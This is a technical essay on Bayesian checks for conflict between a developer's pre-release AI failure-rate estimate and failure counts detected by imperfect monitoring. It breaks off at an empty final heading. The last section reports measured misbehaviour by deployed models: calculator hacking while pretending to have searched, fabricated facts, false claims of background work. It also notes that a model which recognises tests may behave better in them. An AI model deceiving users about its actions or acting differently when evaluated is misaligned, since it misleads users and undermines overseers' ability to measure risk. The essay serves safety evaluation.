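# Prior-data conflict: when deployment failure counts contradict a pre-release risk estimate

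## The pre-release estimate, the detected count and the detection rate

Bayesian statistics expresses beliefs as probabilities and revises them as data arrive. Prior-data conflict occurs when the data are plausible only for values of an unknown quantity that had little probability under the earlier belief. Here, an AI developer estimates before release how often a model will fail, then releases it and counts failures. A failure can be any behaviour the developer has decided to track, such as giving instructions for making a nerve agent or falsely claiming to have run a piece of code. If the count is high, either the estimate was wrong or it was correct and the high count was due to chance. It is hard to tell which, because developers detect only some of the failures that occur.

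Suppose a developer estimates 1 failure per million conversations, and users then hold 10 million conversations with the model. The developer's monitoring catches roughly one failure in ten, and so far it has caught 8. If the estimate was right, we would expect about 10 failures in all, and monitoring would have caught about 1.

### Where a pre-release estimate comes from

The simplest way to estimate the failure rate before release is to run the model on a set of test prompts and divide the number of failures by the number of prompts. This is nearly useless for rare failures. If the true rate is 1 per million, a thousand test conversations have a 0.1% chance of containing even one failure, and a thousand conversations without a failure are compatible (at the usual 95% level) with any rate up to about 3,000 per million. The developer would need around 3 million tests without a failure to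 lower that limit to 1 per million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

Researchers therefore extrapolate from test prompts to a much larger deployment. Jones and colleagues measure the probability that the model shows the bad behaviour in response to each test prompt. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest probabilities, on a transformed scale, and extend the line to predict the highest probabilities in deployment.

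*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, how to measure the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt when that probability is tiny. The researchers use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that fails often, sample answers from that version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the unsafe one. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It is useful because sampling one answer per prompt misses most of the prompts that can produce a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was sampled once, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when each was sampled 10,000 times.

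A developer with an earlier model already in use can also simulate traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) have the new model write the next reply in real past conversations and count the failures. The resulting rates can inform the decision to release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as a complement to targeted evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

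None of these methods gives an exact number. When Jones and colleagues forecast risk at 90,000 samples from 900, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. They drew the test and deployment prompts from the same distribution, which makes the task easier than forecasting for a real release. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Measurement error adds to the uncertainty. Williams and colleagues, like Angell and colleagues, use automated graders to label failures, and graders make mistakes. Jones and colleagues mostly do without graders, but in most of their experiments they measure a stand-in for the failure, such as the probability that the model produces one particular harmful sentence or a key word from it. An estimate of "1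 per million" is therefore best read as the middle of a range, and the developer still has to say how wide that range is.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The width matters because without it the data have nothing to work on. Write λ for the true failure rate, in failures per million conversations, and λ0 for the pre-release estimate, so that λ0 = 1 in the example. The prior is a probability distribution over λ that the developer holds before any deployment data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the count the developer actually got, worked out for each possible value of λ. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, which is the distribution over λ after the count:

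posterior(λ) ∝ prior(λ) × likelihood(λ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to"; a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Bayes' rule multiplies each rate's prior probability by the likelihood of the observed count, so a rate with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability. A developer who treats an estimate of "1 per million" as certain puts all the prior probability on that rate, and no count, whether 8 or 8,000, can change it. Most real estimates come without a stated distribution, so someone has to choose one before the deployment data can count for or against the estimate, and that choice strongly affects the conclusion.

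### Counting failures when monitoring misses most of them

The exposure N is the amount of use, in millions of conversations. If each conversation has a small chance of failure and failures occur independently, the total number of failures, detected or not, very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. Its only parameter is its mean, which here is Nλ, where λ is the failure rate per million conversations. With N = 10 and λ = 1, the mean is 10 failures.

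The conversations need not all be equally risky. Some prompts may be thousands of times more dangerous than others, and the total still comes out close to Poisson provided each individual risk is small and one failure does not make the next more likely. (A jailbreak that spreads through a web forum would break that last condition.)

Poisson counts are noisier than people tend to expect. Angell and colleagues imagine a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, so the expected number of harmful outputs is one a day. They also use this expected number as the approximate probability of at least one harmful output in a day, but that approximation only works when the expected number is well below one. The Poisson probability is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%, so more than a third of days would have no harmful outputs.

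Now bring in the monitoring. Let d, the detection rate, be the probability that monitoring catches a failure that has occurred, independently for each failure, and let K be the detected count. If f failures occur, the probability of catching exactly k of them is C(f, k) d^k (1 − d)^(f−k), where C(f, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from f. The developer does not know f, so the calculation has to average over every possible value:

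P(K = k) = Σ [e^(−Nλ) (Nλ)^f / f!] × C(f, k) d^k (1 − d)^(f−k), summed over all f ≥ k

Let j = f − k stand for the missed failures. The terms that contain j collect into the sum of ((1 − d)Nλ)^j / j!, which is the series for e^((1−d)Nλ). That factor cancels most of e^(−Nλ) and leaves

P(K = k) = e^(−dNλ) (dNλ)^k / k!

The detected count is therefore also Poisson, with mean dNλ. Statisticians call this thinning. The product dN is the effective exposure. Ten million conversations at a detection rate of 0.1 give exactly as much information about λ as 1 million conversations under perfect monitoring. If the true rate is 1 per million, the developer should expect one detection on average in either case. The probability is 37% for no detections, 37% for one, 18% for two, and 8% for three or more.

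The missed failures are also Poisson, with mean (1 − d)Nλ, and are independent of the detected ones. If the true rate were 1 per million, the developer should expect 9 missed failures whether monitoring had caught none or 8. Eight detections imply 80 failures in total only if the developer estimates the rate from the detected count.

With dN = 1, the likelihood of 8 detections is e^(−λ) λ^8 / 8!. This is about 9 in a million at λ = 1 and 0.8% at λ = 3, and it reaches its maximum of 14% at λ = 8. In general, the likelihood peaks at K/(dN), the detected count divided by the effective exposure. The estimate from the data alone is therefore 8 failures per million, a rate that makes the count about 15,000 times likelier than the developer's estimate does. Because 8 is a small count, the exact 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 3.5 to 15.8 per million.

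All of this assumes d = 0.1, and we can't check that figure from the count. In the formula for K, the detection rate and the failure rate appear only as the product dλ, so any two pairs with the same product predict the same counts. Eight detections in 10 million conversations give an estimate of dλ = 0.8 per million. The true failure rate would then be 1 per million, matching the pre-release estimate, if monitoring catches 80% of failures, but 80 per million if it catches only 1%.

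More traffic does not help to separate d from λ either. After a billion conversations and 800 detections, the developer would know the product dλ to within a few per cent, but would still not know d or λ individually. Evidence about d has to come from another source, such as planting known failures in the logs and counting how many the monitoring catches. Without such evidence, d is an assumption, and any failure rate calculated from it depends on that assumption.

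### The gamma prior and its update

The gamma distribution is the usual prior for Poisson counts, mostly because it makes the algebra easy. It has a shape parameter a and a rate parameter b (which is not the failure rate), and its density at λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). Its mean is a/b and its variance is a/b².

The developer in the example holds a moderately confident prior, gamma(2, 2). Its mean is 2/2 = 1 per million, which matches the estimate, and its standard deviation is 0.71. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from 0.12 to 2.8 per million. Jones and colleagues sometimes erred by more than a factor of ten. If the developer's estimate were too low by a factor of ten, the true rate would be 10 per million, and gamma(2, 2) assigns a probability of about 4 in 100 million to rates that high or higher.

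To update, multiply the prior by the likelihood and drop everything that does not involve λ:

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) × λ^K e^(−dNλ) = λ^(a+K−1) e^(−(b+dN)λ)

The right-hand side has the same form as a gamma density, so the posterior is gamma(a + K, b + dN). The developer only has to add the detected count, K, to the shape and the effective exposure, dN, to the rate.

Because b is added directly to dN, the prior is equivalent to b million perfectly monitored conversations. A gamma(2, 2) prior is equivalent to 2 million such conversations with 2 failures. A gamma(20, 20) prior has the same mean of 1 per million but is equivalent to 20 million conversations with 20 failures. A great deal of realistic testing might justify the stronger prior, but it would be hard to justify from a thousand test prompts.

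With K = 8 and dN = 1, gamma(2, 2) becomes gamma(10, 3), whose mean is 10/3, or 3.3 per million. The same figure comes out as a weighted average of the estimate and the rate that the data alone suggest:

(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 8 = 3.3

The weights are the prior exposure (2 million) and the effective exposure (1 million), each divided by their total of 3 million. If the developer had started from gamma(20, 20), which has the same prior mean, the same 8 detections would have given a posterior mean of 28/21, or about 1.3 per million. With a gamma prior, the posterior mean is always a weighted average of the prior mean and the rate estimated from the detections, however much the two differ.

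Engineers have long had to combine a general estimate with one system's own record. The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives methods for estimating generic and plant-specific failure rates for nuclear plant components, and for quantifying the uncertainty in those rates. A generic rate can serve as the prior for a particular plant, much as a pre-release estimate serves as the prior for a particular deployment.

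The release limit is the failure rate above which the developer would have decided differently about the release. In this example it is 3 per million. Under gamma(2, 2), the probability of a rate above 3 was 1.7%, so the release looked safe given the developer's beliefs.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release estimate | λ0 | 1 per million conversations |
| Prior | gamma(a, b) | gamma(2, 2) |
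| Exposure | N | 10 million conversations |
| Detection rate (assumed) | d | 0.1 |
| Effective exposure | dN | 1 million conversations |
| Detections expected at λ0 | dNλ0 | 1 |
| Detected count | K | 8 |
| Rate the data alone suggest | K/(dN) | 8 per million |
| Posterior mean | (a + K)/(b + dN) | 3.3 per million |
| Release limit | none | 3 per million |

### Surprise, the current rate and the release decision

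Those 8 detections raise three separate questions. Is the count surprising, given what the developer believed at release? What is the failure rate now? Does the release decision still stand?

To judge how surprising the count of 8 is, the developer compares it with the counts the prior made likely. A very surprising count is a sign that something is wrong, perhaps the prior or the assumed detection rate, but the new failure rate comes from the posterior. The gamma update can produce a reasonable-looking posterior even when the prior was badly wrong, so a developer who looks only at the posterior mean of 3.3 will not see that the estimate and the count differ by a factor of eight. Whether the release still stands depends on how much of the posterior lies above the release limit, and on how bad it would be to leave the model in service if the failure rate is that high.

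Doubt about the estimate and doubt about the release don't always go together. If the release limit in the example were 20 per million instead of 3, the 8 detections would be just as surprising and would cast just as much doubt on the estimate. But the release would probably be fine, because even the rate estimated from the data alone is well under 20. If the limit stayed at 3 but the developer had estimated 2.5 per million and then detected 4 failures, the developer would have no particular reason to distrust the estimate, because a count of 4 or more occurs about a quarter of the time when the true rate is 2.5. The developer would still have a fairly good reason to reconsider the release, because the estimate was already close to the limit and the rate estimated from the data alone, 4 per million, is over it.

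## Checking whether a detected count is surprising under the developer's prior

The developer expected about 1 detection and got 8. How surprising that is depends on how sure the developer was of the estimate. Eight detections would be very unlikely under a prior that put all its probability on a rate of 1 per million, but less so under one that gave some probability to 4 or 5 per million. The prior predictive distribution gives the probability of each possible detected count, calculated from the prior, the exposure and the detection rate without using the actual count.

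### The predictive distribution for a gamma prior

Simulation is one way to get this distribution. Each run draws a failure rate λ from the prior, then draws a detected count from the Poisson distribution with mean dNλ. Over many runs, the share that end in a count of k approximates the predictive probability of k.

With a gamma prior we can skip the simulation and average the Poisson probability over the prior directly:

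P(K = k) = ∫ [e^(−dNλ) (dNλ)^k / k!] × [b^a λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) / Γ(a)] dλ

Here Γ is the gamma function, which equals (n − 1)! for a whole number n. The terms that contain λ collect into λ^(a+k−1) e^(−(b+dN)λ), and the integral of that expression from zero to infinity is Γ(a+k) / (b+dN)^(a+k). Substituting it gives

P(K = k) = [Γ(a+k) / (k! Γ(a))] × [b/(b+dN)]^a × [dN/(b+dN)]^k

This is the negative binomial distribution with size a and success probability b/(b+dN). For the developer's gamma(2, 2) prior and an effective exposure of 1 million, the success probability is 2/3 and the formula shrinks to

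P(K = k) = (k + 1) × (2/3)² × (1/3)^k

Summing the terms from k onwards gives the predictive tail probability, the chance of a count of k or more. For this prior it is (1/3)^k × (1 + 2k/3).

| Detected count | Probability of exactly this count | Probability of this count or more | The same tail if the rate were known to be exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.296 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
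| 2 | 0.148 | 0.259 | 0.264 |
| 3 | 0.066 | 0.111 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.0006 |
| 8 | 0.0006 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

Under the prior, the chance of 8 or more detections is about 1 in 1,000. That makes the count very surprising, but the chance is roughly a hundred times higher than it would be if the developer treated the estimate as exact. The difference comes from uncertainty about λ. The predictive variance is 1.5, of which 1 is ordinary Poisson noise and 0.5 comes from the spread of the prior. Under the narrower gamma(20, 20) prior, the chance of 8 or more detections is only about 3 in 100,000.

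The predictive calculation allows for noise in the count, since a true rate of 4 per million could also produce 8 detections. Looking up the rate estimated from the data alone, 8 per million, directly in the prior ignores that noise and overstates the conflict. Under gamma(2, 2), the probability of a true rate of 8 or more is about 2 in a million, which is about 500 times smaller than the predictive tail probability. The two probabilities get closer with more data. With ten times the effective exposure and 80 detections, the estimated rate would be the same but much less noisy, and the predictive tail probability would fall to about 7 in a million.

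### Why the check uses only the total count

The general idea comes from the statistician George Box, who proposed in 1980 that analysts check a Bayesian model by comparing the observed data with the model's prior predictive distribution. If the data fall among outcomes the model made very improbable, something in the model is probably wrong.

A surprising result from Box's check could reflect a problem with either the prior or the sampling model, which here is the assumption that detections follow a Poisson distribution. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) separates the two. The sampling model fails if the data are surprising at every possible failure rate, whereas in a prior-data conflict some rates still fit the data. To test for conflict alone, Evans and Moshonov restrict Box's check to the minimal sufficient statistic, which is the most condensed summary of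 the data that keeps all their information about the unknown rate. For Poisson counts with a known exposure, that summary is the total count, K.

Their reason is a theorem that once the value of a sufficient statistic is known, the distribution of the rest of the data does not depend on the prior. The rest of the data therefore provides no evidence about whether the prior was wrong.

Suppose the 10 million conversations in the running example were spread evenly over ten days. Given that monitoring caught 8 failures in total, each was equally likely to fall on any of the ten days, whatever the value of λ. The probability that all 8 would fall on the same day is about 1 in 10 million, so a check on the day-by-day record could flag that pattern. But the pattern wouldn't be evidence against the developer's prior, which concerns only the failure rate. The assumption that failures are independent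 is more likely to be wrong, and the developer should test it before testing the prior.

Evans and Moshonov make a similar argument about features of the data whose distribution does not depend on the unknown quantity. In their example, a scientist takes a measurement with one of two instruments, chosen at random, one noisier than the other. The scientist should compare the reading with what the prior predicts for the instrument actually used, since the choice of instrument reveals nothing about the thing measured. The same applies to traffic, as long as its volume is unrelated to the failure rate. A developer who forecast 10 million conversations and got 30 million should use 30 million in the predictive distribution. Otherwise, failures due to the extra traffic will look like evidence of a higher failure rate.

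A simulated demonstration of the check used a Beta(5, 20) prior for a success probability, which has a mean of 0.2 and lies mostly below one half. Ten trials generated with a true success probability of 0.9 gave 9 successes and a p-value of 0.000117. Ten trials generated with a true probability of 0.25, a value quite likely under the prior, gave 1 success and a p-value of 0.74. The mismatch in the first case was extreme, so the demonstration shows that the check catches gross errors but doesn't show how often it catches mild ones.

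### High counts, low counts and stopping rules

Evans and Moshonov calculate the p-value in that example differently from the tail probability in the table above. They add up the predictive probabilities of every outcome that is no more probable than the observed one, whether higher or lower. With 9 successes in ten, the only such outcomes are 9 and 10, so their p-value is an upper tail probability. The same is true in the running example, because under gamma(2, 2) with an effective exposure of 1 million, each count is less probable than the one before it, and the outcomes no more probable than 8 are 8 and above.

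The two measures give different results when the prior implies a fair number of detections. Suppose the prior is gamma(20, 20) and the effective exposure is 10 million, so the developer expects 10 detections, but monitoring catches none. The probability of zero detections is 0.0003. The density-based p-value is about 0.001, which indicates a clear conflict, but the probability of "zero or more" detections is 1, so that measure misses it.

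For a release decision, the upper tail is the better measure because the worry is that the true rate is higher than the developer claimed. Including improbably low counts would mix evidence that the model is worse than claimed with evidence that it is better. I would not ignore a very low count, though, because a monitoring system that has stopped working also produces zeros.

The upper tail has a further advantage, which concerns when the developer stops to look. Evans and Moshonov found that their p-value can depend on the stopping rule even when the data carry the same information about the unknown probability. With a uniform prior on a success probability and a number of trials fixed in advance, no result ever counts as a conflict. If the experimenter instead continues until the first success, and it arrives after 99 failures, the p-value is 0.01. (They put this down to the uniform prior,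 which treats a success probability of zero as a live possibility, when under the second design an experiment with that probability would never end.)

The upper tail for detections does not change in this way. If one developer plans to review the count after 10 million conversations and another plans to review it at the eighth detection, both get 0.001, because the eighth detection arrives within 10 million conversations exactly when the count at 10 million is at least 8. A developer who recalculates every morning and stops on the first alarming day has a higher chance of a false alarm, which the table does not account for.

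### Other ways to measure the conflict

Statisticians have proposed other statistics to compare with the prior predictive distribution, partly because the density-based p-value for continuous data can change when the analyst re-expresses the same summary on a different scale, such as a logarithmic one. In *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016) avoid this problem by using the divergence between the prior and the posterior to measure how far the data moved the analyst's beliefs. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. They then calculate how often data generated from the prior predictive distribution would produce a divergence at least as large.

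In the running example, 8 detections change the developer's gamma(2, 2) prior to gamma(10, 3). The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, the most familiar measure of this kind, is about 2.7. A count of 1, which the developer expected, gives 0.04, and a count of 0 gives 0.14. The divergence rises as the count increases from 1, so only counts of 8 or more move beliefs at least as far as 8 does. Their total probability is 0.001, the same as before.

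A second approach is to check whether a slightly different prior would have predicted the data better. In *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019) place the original prior inside a larger family of priors. They then calculate the score, which is the rate at which the log predictive probability of the data changes as the prior moves away from the original within that family. A large score in the chosen direction means that moving the prior slightly that way would make the observed data more probable.

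Suppose the developer lets the second parameter of gamma(2, b) fall below 2, which stretches the prior towards higher rates. The log predictive probability is 2 log b − (2 + K) log(b + 1), plus terms without b. Its rate of change as b falls from 2 is (K − 1)/3, which is zero for the expected count of 1 and 7/3 for a count of 8. Since this rate of change increases with K, the check is again based on the probability of 8 or more detections.

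A developer with one unknown rate and one count loses nothing by using the simple tail probability. The other methods matter more when the prior covers many quantities, such as separate failure rates for dozens of kinds of conversation. The score check lets the analyst test for one suspected fault in the prior. Nott and colleagues tried it on a prior for regression coefficients whose tail heaviness was in doubt. In their simulations, it could outperform an existing test when there were fewer coefficients than observations, but it did worse when there were more.

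A developer should not use the popular posterior predictive check for this purpose, because it uses the data twice. It updates the distribution with the count, then compares that same count with what the updated distribution predicts for a fresh run of the same size. After 8 detections the posterior is gamma(10, 3), which gives a new count of 8 or more a probability of 4%, forty times the prior predictive figure.

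More data make the problem worse. Suppose the developer runs a billion conversations at the same detection rate and gets 800 detections. It is then nearly certain (assuming d is right) that the true rate is about eight times the estimate, and the prior predictive tail probability is 2 in a million. Yet the posterior predictive probability of a count of 800 or more is above one third, because the posterior has moved almost all the way to 8 per million. The count passes the posterior predictive check because the check uses this updated rate instead of the estimate it was supposed to test. Evans and Moshonov note that M. J. Bayarri and James Berger had argued in 2000 against the general use of posterior predictive checks even for testing sampling models. Such a check can still help show whether a fitted model reproduces the data, but not whether the pre-release estimate was any good.

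### Priors too wide to contradict

A developer can avoid being contradicted by choosing a vaguer prior, because a sufficiently wide prior spreads its predictions over so many counts that no particular high count is surprising. For example, a gamma(1, b) prior has mean 1/b per million, and at an effective exposure of 1 million its predictive probability of 8 or more detections is [1/(1 + b)]^8. This probability is 0.004 when the prior mean is 1 per million, 0.47 when it is 10 per million, and 0.92 when it is 100 per million. As b approaches zero, the probability of detecting at least any fixed number of failures approaches 1.

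Evans and Moshonov prove the same for a normal prior, where the p-value tends to 1 as the prior's variance grows. They suggest that a prior is "noninformative" only if no data could conflict with it. Which priors meet this condition depends somewhat on the check. A uniform prior on a success probability never fails their test when the number of trials is fixed, but Nott and colleagues found that one version of the divergence check flags it when nearly all the trials succeed or nearly all fail.

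Widening the prior makes 8 detections unsurprising only if the mean is also allowed to rise. If the developer keeps the expected rate at 1 per million and widens a gamma prior around that mean, most of the probability moves close to zero to balance the long upper tail. Across the range of such priors I tried, the chance of 8 or more detections never exceeded about 4%. For a prior of any shape with that mean, the chance cannot exceed 1 in 8, because the expected count is 1.

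A prior wide enough to avoid conflict with the detected count may also be too wide to justify release. Under the gamma(1, 0.01) prior, which has a mean of 100 per million, 8 detections are unsurprising, but there is also a 97% probability that the rate exceeds the release limit of 3 per million. A developer who held that prior could not have used it to call the model safe. The gamma(2, 2) prior supported the release because it ruled out most high rates, which is also why 8 detections can contradict it.

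### Where to draw the line

The developer needs to choose a tail probability below which to conclude that the prior was wrong. A similar problem arises in clinical trials that combine earlier evidence with data from new patients. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes a software package that runs Box's check for such trials with a default threshold of 0.05, which Penn justifies as common practice. Nott and colleagues also used 0.05 as a working cut-off in their simulations, though no theorem singles out that number.

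In the running example, a cut-off of 0.05 means that 4 detections are enough to signal a conflict. A cut-off of 0.01 requires 6, and one of 0.001 requires 8. These counts change with the detection rate. A lower cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more real conflicts. If the developer's prior fairly describes how such models turn out, a threshold of 4 detections raises a false alarm 4.5% of the time. If the developer tracks 20 independent kinds of failure with a similar prior for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 60%. If the true rate is 3 per million, three times the estimate, there is about a 65% chance that monitoring catches fewer than 4 failures and the conflict goes unnoticed. The developer should choose the cut-off before the count comes in, considering the effort of an investigation and the harm of the failure.

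The method of calculation can matter as much as the threshold. By default, bayprior replaces both the prior and the data with normal distributions. Doing this by hand for 4 detections, with the square root of the count as its standard error, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.16, which is not a conflict at the 0.05 level. The exact upper-tail probability is 0.045, which is a conflict. For 8 detections, the approximation gives 0.016 and the exact calculation gives 0.001. The package also has an exact option, which uses the negative binomial distribution for count data with a gamma prior and is the better choice when there are few failures. Penn does not assess how often the package's checks raise false alarms, and leaves that to a companion paper.

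The package also reports the tail probability p in bits, as −log₂(p), to discourage people from treating the threshold as a verdict. For 8 detections this is 10 bits, which is as surprising as ten heads in a row from a fair coin. Ten heads in a row is a reason to examine the coin, but the 1 in 1,000 chance of that run is not the probability that the coin is fair. Likewise, a predictive tail probability of 0.001 is not the probability that the estimate was right.

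### If the prior is a sincere belief

Some Bayesians object to checking the count against the prior at all. They hold that a prior describes what someone believed before seeing the data, and the posterior describes what that person should believe now. On this view, if the developer really did believe gamma(2, 2), then 8 detections lead to gamma(10, 3) and there is nothing left to check.

Evans and Moshonov concede that someone might find a conflict and keep the prior anyway. They reply that knowing whether a conflict exists and how much it affects the conclusions is still informative, particularly when other people will use the results. This reply is modest, but I think it is enough for a pre-release estimate, because the people who rely on the figure, such as users and regulators, never held the developer's prior. They need to know about the conflict, and they can't see it from the posterior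 mean.

The objection also assumes that the prior captures everything the developer believed, which few priors do. Someone who writes down gamma(2, 2) after a round of testing has probably not thought hard about whether a rate above 8 should have a probability of 2 in a million or 2 in a hundred. A conflict is a reason to think about it.

The nuclear industry faces the same situation when it uses an industry-wide failure rate as the prior for a single plant. In 2021, Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt of Idaho National Laboratory published average failure rates for components at US commercial nuclear plants. According to *Appendix B Generic Failure Data*, a reference table adapted partly from their report, they caution that anyone using these distributions as priors should check that they are consistent with the plant's own data. A component that fails far more often than the industry average may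 be badly maintained or have a different design, and averaging its record with those from other plants would hide that.

If the check finds a conflict, Evans and Moshonov prefer to collect more data, because they think it is hard to justify adjusting the prior just to remove the conflict. They also suggest comparing the conclusion with the one that a noninformative prior would give, and ignoring the conflict if the difference is too small to matter. After 8 detections, the most probable failure rate is 3 per million under the developer's prior and 8 per million under a flat one, so the choice of prior determines whether the model is over the release limit. After 800 detections in 100 million conversations, the two rates would be 7.85 and 8 per million, and the conflict could be ignored.

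Nott and colleagues put more weight on finding out why the conflict arose. They give the example of a prior taken from an earlier experiment whose data turn out to have been misreported. Replacing that prior is clearly legitimate, even though the new data prompted the investigation. A developer might likewise discover that the pre-release tests left out a language in which the model fails often. Nott and colleagues add that a conflict is worth investigating even when there are enough data to outweigh the prior, because it may reveal a mistake in how the analysts understood the problem. A developer who doesn't correct that mistake will carry it into the estimate for the next model.

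## How far production rates have departed from pre-release forecasts

The developer's gamma(2, 2) prior assigns almost no probability to a true rate eight times the estimate. Whether this prior is justified depends on how wrong pre-release forecasts tend to be. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, where Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour and then measured the rates in production.

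### How OpenAI made and checked the forecasts

The researchers simulated the release by having GPT-5.4 reply to past conversations from the previous model, GPT-5.2. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, then checked each reply for 20 categories of misbehaviour, using a fixed prompt for each category. Eleven categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment and extremist propaganda, and nine cover misalignment, such as inventing the results of a tool. The share of replies that the grader flagged became the forecast. After release, the researchers ran the same grader and prompts on the replies GPT-5.4 had given to users.

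The production sample contained about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026, and about 600,000 conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, programming traffic and conversations with file attachments, so the rates cover only part of the models' use.

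OpenAI correctly describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but the study uses a second set that the team registered after the model's release. The team registered the first set on 6 March, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered the second set on 20 April, when the model had been in use for weeks. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until 21 April, so the team made the second set without knowing the outcome. The categories, measurement window, hypotheses and statistical tests stayed the same.

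After seeing the results, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes in the baselines they compared the simulation with. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better than it was. The final significance tests are therefore not blind, although the forecasts are.

### What the production counts showed

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models, with the two earlier models forecast retrospectively), the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because the categories differ so much in frequency that any forecast that ranks the common ones above the rare ones will correlate well with the outcome. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in fewer than 5. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories alone, the published rates give a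 correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change from GPT-5.2.

The study's main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat that "no change" assumption, and the data did not support it. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the actual production count. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). It beat a second baseline, which extrapolated from OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts, in 6 of the 9 categories where the comparison was possible. The p-value for that result was 0.006 before the corrections and 0.047 after.

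The simulation had a smaller error than the "no change" forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between the two models, but in only 3 of the other 9. It therefore looks more useful where rates changed, but "no change" is bound to do badly in categories picked because they changed, and nobody knows before a release which those will be.

Based on the published rates, the simulation's forecasts were too high or too low by a median factor of 1.47, compared with 1.53 for "no change". The worst error was a factor of 20.7 for the simulation and 5.1 for "no change". The table below lists the simulation's five largest underestimates and three largest overestimates, with rates per 100,000 replies.

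| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 20.7× too low |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× too low |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× too low |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× too low |
| Claims of real-world experience | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2× too low |
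| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5× too high |
| Claims of background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5× too high |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4× too high |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this behavior would become six times rarer, but it became three times more common. Chance can't explain an error that large. For the study's roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about 3 flagged replies, while the production rate corresponds to about 70.

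The nine largest errors were also all underestimates, which are the worse kind of error for a developer deciding on a release because they make the model look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues list the rates behind the retrospective forecasts for nine disallowed-content categories, and in those categories the five largest errors were underestimates for both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All three sets of forecasts came from similar simulations and the same kind of grader, so one persistent bias may explain the pattern in all of them.

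### Simulation faults and changes in traffic

A forecast of this kind can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these two errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4. This run uses the new model's real traffic, so any remaining gap from the production rate comes from the simulation. They also compared this run with the original forecast, which ran GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2 conversations. Both runs use the same model and simulated environment, so the difference between them comes from the traffic.

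The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product, a problem they say they have since fixed.

Tools are harder to fix, because the result of a web search or file edit depends on a state of the world that has since changed. In a separate test on coding tasks inside OpenAI, the researchers had a language model simulate the tools' responses, then asked a second model to pick the real transcript. The second model chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no extra information. It did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, when the simulating model could consult sources including the original conversation, the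 code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses.

Differences in traffic still affect how well forecasts match production rates. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, though OpenAI was also changing its system prompts during this time. When the researchers made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75× to 2.44×.

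The models didn't seem to treat the simulation as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use, it classed about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for conventional tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, which is another reason forecasts based on conventional tests could be too low.

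### Fitting a distribution to the errors

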